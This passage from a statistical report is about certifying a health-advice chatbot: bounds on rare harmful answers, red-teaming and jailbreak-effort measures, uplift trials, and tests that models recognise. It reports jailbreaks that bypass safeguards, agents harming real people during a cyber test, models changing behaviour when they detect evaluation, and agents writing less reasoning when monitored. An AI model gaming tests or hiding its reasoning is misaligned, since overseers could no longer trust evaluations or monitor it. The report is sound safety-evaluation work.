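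The ministry could still try something similar. Suppose it limits the chatbot to questions about taking two medicines together, both covered in the ministry's leaflets. The chatbot either gives a whole answer or sends the person to a pharmacist, so no filter can remove a warning from an answer. Clinicians label 1,000 answers and find a material false statement in 30 of them.

At α = 1%, the conformal threshold withholds 21 of the 30 false answers and lets nine through. If 150 correct answers also score below the threshold, the chatbot declines 171 questions and answers 829. The nine false answers are then 0.9% of all questions but 1.1% of the answers people receive. With worse scoring, the chatbot might have to decline 800 questions, and nine false answers would be 4.5% of the 200 it gave. The conformal guarantee would be the same in both cases, so Certificate B has to specify whether a refusal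 counts as an answer.

The ministry also asked for 95% confidence, which an average over possible labelled sets doesn't provide. To provide it, the assessor can start with the highest threshold and lower it only while the data still show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is within the limit. With 1,000 labelled answers, the chatbot could let through at most four false ones, as in the calculation for Certificate B. It would therefore have to withhold at least 26 of the 30 false answers, and would lose more correct ones as a result.

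This would be a useful guarantee for one kind of question. It would lapse if the supplier replaced the model, and the clinicians would need another 100 hours to label a new set of answers. It wouldn't protect someone who forgot to mention a third medicine.

Certificate A would require an impractical number of labelled answers. With n labelled answers, the conformal formula can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 1 million would require at least 999,999.

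## How many tests it takes to rule out rare harm

Suppose the assessor draws 1,000 questions at random from real traffic, and the clinicians find no seriously harmful answer among the chatbot's replies. A chatbot that gave one seriously harmful answer in 10,000, which is 100 times Certificate A's limit of 1 in 1 million, would get the same result about nine times out of ten. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot meets the limit, and the assessor can calculate exactly how much it rules out.

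### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the chatbot's true rate of seriously harmful answers. A single answer is free of serious harm with probability 1 − p, so n independent answers are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

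p ≈ 3/n.

At any higher rate, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The assessor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3/n. For a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a month, this works out as follows:

| Clean answers | Highest rate still compatible | Seriously harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 30,000 |
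| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Certificate A requires about 3 million clean answers. The chatbot produces that many in nine days, but a panel of three clinicians would need a combined 300,000 hours to read them, more than 150 years of full-time work for one person.

Published safety results often report zero failures from far smaller samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an experiment in which a specially trained OpenAI model never misgraded in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 930. They also cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports one kind of failure at 0.0%, and comment that a reported zero does not establish the true rate.

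### If the test finds a failure

One harmful answer in 3 million doesn't show that the chatbot is over the limit, but it does mean that the sample is too small to show that it's under. With one failure allowed, the equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and its solution is p ≈ 4.7/n. The assessor then needs about 4.7 million answers with no more than one failure among them. With two failures, the number rises to 6.3 million.

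The assessor has to choose one of these plans before starting. Testing 3 million answers, and going on to 4.7 million only if a failure turns up, would give a chatbot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

In practice the ministry would want its supplier to fix whatever caused the failure. That would change the system, so the count would go back to zero. The fix would probably make the chatbot safer, but it might also break something else, and nobody could tell from the old answers.

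As with Certificate B, a chatbot must be well within the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it gives a seriously harmful answer once in 2 million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million answers without a failure. At once in 10 million, the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 58 million answers.

Certificate A permits ten seriously harmful answers a month, or 60 over its six months. If the ministry decided that this was too many and wanted a 95% chance of a month with none, the rate of such answers would have to be about 1 in 195 million. Showing that would take about 584 million clean answers, or nearly five years of the chatbot's traffic.

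### Missed harm and repeated questions

The 3/n bound assumes that whoever reads the answers recognises every harmful one. If a judge model screens them and catches only 90% of the harmful ones, the chance of detecting a failure in any one answer is 0.9p, so the bound becomes 3/(0.9n), or about 3.3/n. The bound is slightly looser, but clinicians have far less to read. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless answers, they would have to read about 33,000 of 3.3 million answers, which would take the panel a combined 3,300 hours. A health ministry could fund that. But the calculation depends on knowing that the judge catches 90% of real harm. If it caught only 50%, the bound would be 6/n.

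Near-duplicate questions are a more serious problem. Software can easily generate 3 million test questions by writing 100 versions of each of 30,000 originals. But if a chatbot that handles one version safely nearly always handles the other 99 safely too, most of the extra answers add no information. In the extreme case, where the chatbot either passes or fails all 100 versions of a question, the assessor has effectively run 30,000 tests, and the bound is 1 in 10,000.

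Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for this. If each group contains m similar questions and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3 million answers are equivalent to about 275,000 independent ones. The bound is then roughly 1 in 92,000, almost 11 times Certificate A's limit. The assessor would also have to estimate ρ, which is hard when there are no failures to compare.

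Repeated answers to a single question can also depend on one another, for instance when a user asks for another try and the chatbot takes its earlier replies into account. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) address this by predicting how many answers a prompt will produce before the first unsafe one. They borrow their method from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive, since a prompt that has produced no unsafe answer by the end of testing might still produce one later. For a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than predicted. This holds however the answers to one prompt affect each other, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same source. At 90%, the guarantee can still fail for one prompt in ten, which is far more often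 than 1 in 1 million.

### Aircraft software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to software that controls an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. A typical requirement was a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

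Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also studied whether a program's repair history could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

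Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system for which testing could work. If a program receives only one input a day in normal use, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the test is expected to take 1.3 years. A chatbot has a similar advantage, since it can answer test questions on many computers at once. But they point out that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. For medical advice, this checking is nearly all the work of testing.

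The ministry's supplier might suggest testing the model and a separate filter individually, then multiplying their failure rates. This is valid only if the filter catches this model's harmful answers at least as well as it caught the ones used to test it. If the model gives a seriously harmful answer one time in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the product is 1 in 1 million, and each figure seems to need only about 3,000 tests. Aircraft engineers made a similar assumption when they had separate teams write several versions of a program and expected the versions to fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

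The assessor could check the filter on the model's own harmful answers, but would need 3,000 of them to show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones means going through 3 million answers, so the shortcut doesn't reduce the work.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

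That assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before release. They recommended pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

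Ten years later, at the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its total three months earlier was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so it has almost certainly now passed the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's demonstration requires. The demonstration also requires that nobody died, which the mileage alone doesn't show. But Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar streets, or about three crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on those streets.

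Most of this evidence came from cars already in use. Waymo counts miles driven without a human driver in cities where it runs its taxi service, and calls the results "retrospective validation". To decide whether a car is ready for the road, it relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence. The ministry could likewise collect 3 million answers in the first nine days after launch, but the public would read them before the clinicians did.

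A good safety record on one kind of road may also be weak evidence of safety on another. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that the company's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles in Waymo's record.

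### Forecasting the worst questions

A yes-or-no verdict on a single answer reveals little about f(q), the chance that the question draws a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that risk for each question and use the riskiest ones to predict what will happen with many more. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of questions and estimate f(q) for each. This can mean generating many answers and counting the harmful ones. For one particular harmful sentence, software can calculate the chance directly from the model's token probabilities.
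2. Convert each f(q) to a score, −ln(−ln f(q)), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict floods from past water levels, suggests that above a certain point the logarithm of the share of questions exceeding a score falls in a straight line. Fit that line.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

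In the following invented example, the assessor measures the top two rows and forecasts the others:

| Share of questions at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably see no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 questions is likely to include one that draws a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

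Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024, two of them base models. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest f(q) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

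For Certificate A, the more relevant forecast is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every request once. This can be high even if no single request is very risky, because small risks add up. Forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error that size, a predicted rate of 1 in 1 million for the ministry's chatbot could really be 1 in 50,000.

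Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

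The largest extrapolation was to a set about 1,000 times the size of the sample. All the requests came from the same source, and nobody adapted them after seeing the model's replies, as a real attacker would. The method also doesn't attach a confidence level to its forecasts, so an assessor can't use them in place of the 3/n bound. They are more useful as warnings, because the ministry can delay the launch if a forecast is well above the limit, without waiting for someone to get hurt.

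### Proving that a model can fail

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on a model's rate of harm on one fixed prompt.

All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree that splits into thousands of branches at each token. The probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Software explores part of this tree. When the text on a branch counts as harmful, the software stops following that branch and adds its probability to a running total, since in this method no later text can make a harmful answer harmless. The unexplored part of the tree may contain other harmful branches, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Unlike the 3/n bound, it is not subject to sampling error.

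Harmful branches are hard to find among so many. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and used the difference to steer the search. If this steering works badly, the software finds less harm, but the minimum is still valid.

In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers and could only place the rate between zero and 5%. With the same budget, they used the tree search to prove that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names, so some of the counted answers may have been useless to anyone building a bomb.

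The ministry's assessor could use this to refuse a certificate. If one question makes up a thousandth of the traffic and has a proven minimum of 1 harmful answer in 400, that question alone produces 2.5 harmful answers per million, which is over the limit of 1 per million. But a low minimum doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. To prove that the chatbot is within the limit, the software would have to find harmless branches that together account for 99.9999% of the probability. Long answers have far too many branches for that, and the assessor would have to repeat the search for every question the public might ask.

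### Making failures common and working back

Another approach is to make a model fail often enough to study, then calculate how often it fails normally. Reichherzer and colleagues do this for models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to avoid a particular fault. In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords. The code can leak information if its running time varies, so the safe version always takes the same time. After fine-tuning, 2,000 attempts typically contain no faults.

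The method starts from the difference that fine-tuning made to the probability of each token, and reverses it:

ln p(α) = ln p(base) + α × (ln p(base) − ln p(tuned)) + a constant.

At α = −1 this gives the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 the base model before fine-tuning. Positive values push the model further in the unsafe direction. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 attempts were faulty at α = 4.5. The token probabilities in those 124 answers also show how quickly faults become more common as α rises. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, that slope and the measured rate are enough to estimate the failure rate at α = −1.

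The result is sensitive to the slope. With a hypothetical slope of 1.7, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 95,000. With a slope of 1.5, it would be about 1 in 32,000.

Even so, the estimates were fairly good. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of them with direct counts from much larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled answers per estimate, plus some unlabelled ones to choose α. Counting failures directly at that rate can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. Of the two worst estimates for the longer coding tasks, one was about eight times too low and the other five times too high.

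They also tried importance sampling, a standard technique. It gives a failure less weight if the unsafe version of the model makes that failure more likely. It did better on short pieces of code, where there was only one way to fail. On one longer task, the unsafe version never produced the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote, and the estimate was about a seventy-fifth of the true rate.

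Health advice can go wrong in many more ways than a password check, so this could be a serious problem for the ministry. The experiments used only one 8-billion-parameter model, on short coding tasks that software could mark. The supplier would have to provide token probabilities from both versions of its model. Certificate A's limit is also a tenth of the lowest rates the method has estimated. The method could still help a supplier check whether a safety fix worked when ordinary testing finds no failures before or after it.

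### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound doesn't include anything the assessor knew before the test. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses that knowledge to set a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems, and then updates it with the test results.

Suppose the chatbot is either safe, with a rate so low that we can treat it as zero, or unsafe, with one known rate. It then gives 100,000 clean answers. The assessor's confidence that it is safe changes as follows:

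| Confidence before the test | After, if unsafe means 1 in 100,000 | After, if unsafe means 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 55% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the chatbot is safe, and worries only about an unsafe rate of 1 in 100,000, is more than 95% confident after 100,000 clean answers, a thirtieth of the 3 million. But the assessor had most of that confidence before the test. The right-hand column shows how little the test adds when the unsafe rate is only twice the limit, because even an unsafe chatbot would get a clean result 82% of the time.

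Answers from an earlier release could also support a prior. If clinicians had found no serious harm in 2 million of them, and the assessor counted each as equal to a new one, another 1 million clean answers from the new release would be enough. If the assessor gave the old answers half weight because the supplier had retrained the model, the new release would need 2 million. The assessor can't tell from the test results which weight is right.

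A prior of 90% would be reasonable if regulators had followed, say, 50 chatbots built and tested in the same way and found 45 of them within the limit. Checking each chatbot would take millions of judged answers. Expert opinion is much easier to get, but Butler and Finelli rejected it as a basis for assuming that separate programs fail independently, and the same objection applies here. Few experts have seen a failure rate of 1 in 1 million measured in a chatbot, so they have had little chance to learn how accurate their guesses are.

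## Searching for dangerous failures on purpose

The 3/n bound assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people ask. Somebody who wants to misuse a chatbot violates this assumption by trying one wording after another, learning from each refusal and keeping whatever works.

Suppose a particular wording gets the ministry's chatbot to explain how to poison a relative, and it turns up by chance once in 10 million questions. A random sample of 3 million answers would miss it about three times in four. But anyone who finds that wording can use it every day and post it online. Certificate A covers only members of the public who ask health questions for their own use, so the ministry needs separate evidence about people who find and use such wordings.

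Red teaming looks for a model's worst failures. One confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists, however rare it is in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. If a red team gets 40 harmful answers from 1,000 attempts, the 4% rate depends on the team's skill as much as on the model. *CART* (2026) compared a fixed set of test cases with a search that started from those cases and adapted to the model's replies. The adaptive search usually found a higher failure rate in the same model. If a team finds no failures, another team, or the same team with more time or access, might still find some.

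Even a reported success needs checking. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that flagged many attacks on a model as successful. When the researchers read the answers, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. As with judge models, most flags are false alarms when real successes are rare.

People can also read the same answer and disagree about whether it is a dangerous failure. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. In computer security, the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Anthropic points out that professional testers break into systems as part of their job, and that they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have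 permission. A team should therefore write down what counts as a successful attack before it starts.

### What a search has to disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, released in 2026, describes a large search for dangerous failures. The company first described the attackers it was worried about, such as a group planning a multi-billion-dollar break-in to international banking systems. It then concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would have to put in rapidly increasing effort.

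A team that chooses threats in advance can also miss others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the chip maker Nvidia for planning to act on red-team findings only when they concern hazards the company has already named. The paper recommends adding open-ended searches.

Four private organisations spent more than a month searching GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, for dangerous failures. So did the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations and see immediately how it had classified each message. Real attackers can't see either, so a search that found nothing would have been stronger evidence of safety than one by testers without this access. Such access depends on the developer's goodwill, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could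 withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI might not get to test some of their newer models.

OpenAI also spent over 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches, equal to one processor running for 80 years. Searches are limited by safety concerns as well as money. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and resumed most of its testing about two months later.

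The team also needs to decide in advance when it may stop searching. Suppose a team would find a jailbreak every 30 hours on average, at random moments. It would have a 77% chance of finding none in an eight-hour day, so one day without a jailbreak is very weak evidence. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, 90 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the team's average is longer than 30 hours. Neither calculation holds if the team may stop whenever the developer needs a clean result.

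AISI has released a tool that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. That makes sense for measuring a rate. But in a search for a hidden weakness, the count stays at zero until the first find, so stopping once the estimate is stable could end the search too early.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reporting how many distinct, confirmed weaknesses the search found per unit of time, how many kinds of threat they cover, how severe they are, how many reported successes were false, how reliably each weakness can be triggered again, and how much it differs from known attacks. Most of these can't be measured if the search finds nothing. A reader then has to judge the result from the report's description of what the team was looking for, who was on it, what they could see, how long they worked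 and why they stopped.

Before the real search, the ministry's assessor could test the team on an older release of the chatbot with a weakness the assessor already knows about. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to find anything in the new release is very weak evidence that the new release is safe.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

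Safeguards had become harder to bypass, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, roughly 40 times as long.

Each of those times comes from a single search, so luck could account for a lot of the difference. If jailbreaks turn up at random moments, as in the 30-hour example, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 1/39 of the observed ratio to 39 times it, or from about 1 to about 1,600 for an observed ratio of 40. Better evidence that the second system was harder to beat is that the expert used a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

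The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards also varies with the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put it at about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most work into the dangers that worry governments most. The ministry could therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's seven-hour result on biological weapons about how the model handles requests for a lethal dose of a common medicine. Buying a more capable model would not necessarily help either. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the differences between safeguards to how much work developers put into them.

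AISI's later results on GPT-5.6 Sol are less precise. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but AISI expected further searches to find similar ones.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the same model that summer and found none. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's software ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all fields and $24 for cyber requests alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300, and for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 it was more than $14,000.

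Both results for GPT-5.6 Sol can be right. AISI's experts had inside information, and OpenAI fixed what they found before the public could use the model. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker with its own software. It reports that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. Still, anyone who had seen only FAR.AI's result would have badly underestimated what a few hours of skilled work could do.

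No comparable figure is available for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not report how long anyone took to beat Astra.

### Rating a chatbot like a safe

Safe makers can already get a certificate based on how much effort it takes to break in. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood skilled testers using specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. The owner can use the rating to work out how soon a guard has to respond to the alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

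An effort rating for a chatbot could work similarly. OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps making suspicious requests, so an attack that takes seven hours gives the company more chances to notice than one that takes 10 minutes. AISI also describes a benefit to society, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". If the best-defended models are hard to misuse, governments have some time to prepare before criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere.

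The comparison with safes no longer applies once an attack succeeds. A burglar who spends 30 minutes opening one safe usually needs about as long for the next. The first person to jailbreak a chatbot may need seven hours, but others can copy the attack in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI's 10-minute result was an example, because the expert found the weakness already published. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to attack.

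The assessor could still sign a narrower statement:

> Between 1 and 20 March, four specialists who could see the filter's decisions spent 90 hours trying, without success, to make release 4 explain how to poison another person.

That would be useful to the ministry, but it is a record of one search and could be out of date by 21 March. Effort is more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard made up of attacks that other developers' models already withstand. It says that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but that a model that fails is open to attacks with known defences. A ministry could reasonably refuse to buy a model that fails.

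### Whether failed searches add up

Some developers and researchers think that repeated searches build real assurance, because each round leaves attackers fewer weaknesses to find. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that finds failures and retrains the model to remove them. After retraining, the share of attempts that revealed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The best attack from OpenAI's automated searches worked on 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after the company added safeguards. OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, applying what it had learned from one model to the next.

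The opposing view is that these percentages are meaningless against an attacker who adapts. OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker needs only one of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. If ten different attacks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked, and the attacker could then reuse it. Refusals are only one layer of OpenAI's safeguards, but a determined attacker can look for weaknesses in the other layers in the same way.

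If a model's weaknesses are running out, a team should need longer and longer to find each new one, as Butler and Finelli saw with bugs in their programs. The published account of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show this. AISI succeeded in every round, even though OpenAI was making fixes between rounds. The second *ARES* search found far fewer failures, but it was part of the same project as the repair, and a different team might have found others.

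The sceptics are right that failure rates can't set an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker will achieve. Failed searches can still show that an attack has become too slow or expensive for people with little skill or patience, who probably include most of the ministry's would-be poisoners. That evidence weakens whenever the supplier changes the model or somebody publishes a new attack.

### Does the model's help make harm more likely?

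A jailbreak only gets a model to produce text. AISI cautions that this may not indicate the level of risk, since the text may be wrong or useless to a beginner. Human uplift trials directly test whether a model helps people: they give some participants access to it and compare their results with those of participants without access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a laboratory. Of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

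The participants worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance as completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

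Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

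Other results point to a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

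The trial also wasn't a worst-case test. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice using AI might have got more help from the same models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

AISI's studies suggest larger effects. In one, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they used AI instead of the internet alone. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the gap. But AISI also reports that beginners with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. AISI's public summary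 gives no success rates for its laboratory studies, so outsiders can't work out why the results differ.

Both sets of results are of limited use for judging the models people use now. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Since then, Anthropic has judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These are expert judgements about people with far more skill or money than the trial's beginners.

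Finding out how much current models help beginners would take another trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and developers would probably release new models before the trial finished.

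## When the model recognises the test

All the estimates so far assume that f(q), the chance of a bad answer to question q, is the same whether an assessor or a member of the public asks. This kind of assumption is safe for most products, such as a bridge, which carries a test load just as it carries traffic.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but useless for predicting pollution on the road.

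Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. The model computes its answer from all the text it receives, and a test often contains clues, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a company that doesn't exist. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of AI safety tests. If certain kinds of text tend to come from testers, the model can learn that pattern, which can then affect its answers. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

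### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Suppose the assessor asks the ministry's chatbot what dose of a common medicine is lethal, and it refuses to answer. The chatbot may have recognised that this was a test, and may have said so in its reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer. But the result is misleading only if the chatbot refused because it recognised the test, and would have answered a member of the public.

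The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Under Anthropic's published principles, its Claude models should behave this way. They can mention that they might be in a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation gaming" for the opposite, when a model identifies a test and changes its behaviour because of it. *Loss of Oversight* is an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

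Researchers can measure recognition by mixing tests with real conversations and asking the model which is which. They also count remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning. Those counts can miss a lot. Anthropic found that awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was "not always verbalized". The counts can also rise for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the subject, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

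Written reasoning may also become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties people use to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out its working. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved would take six. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a program was monitoring them.

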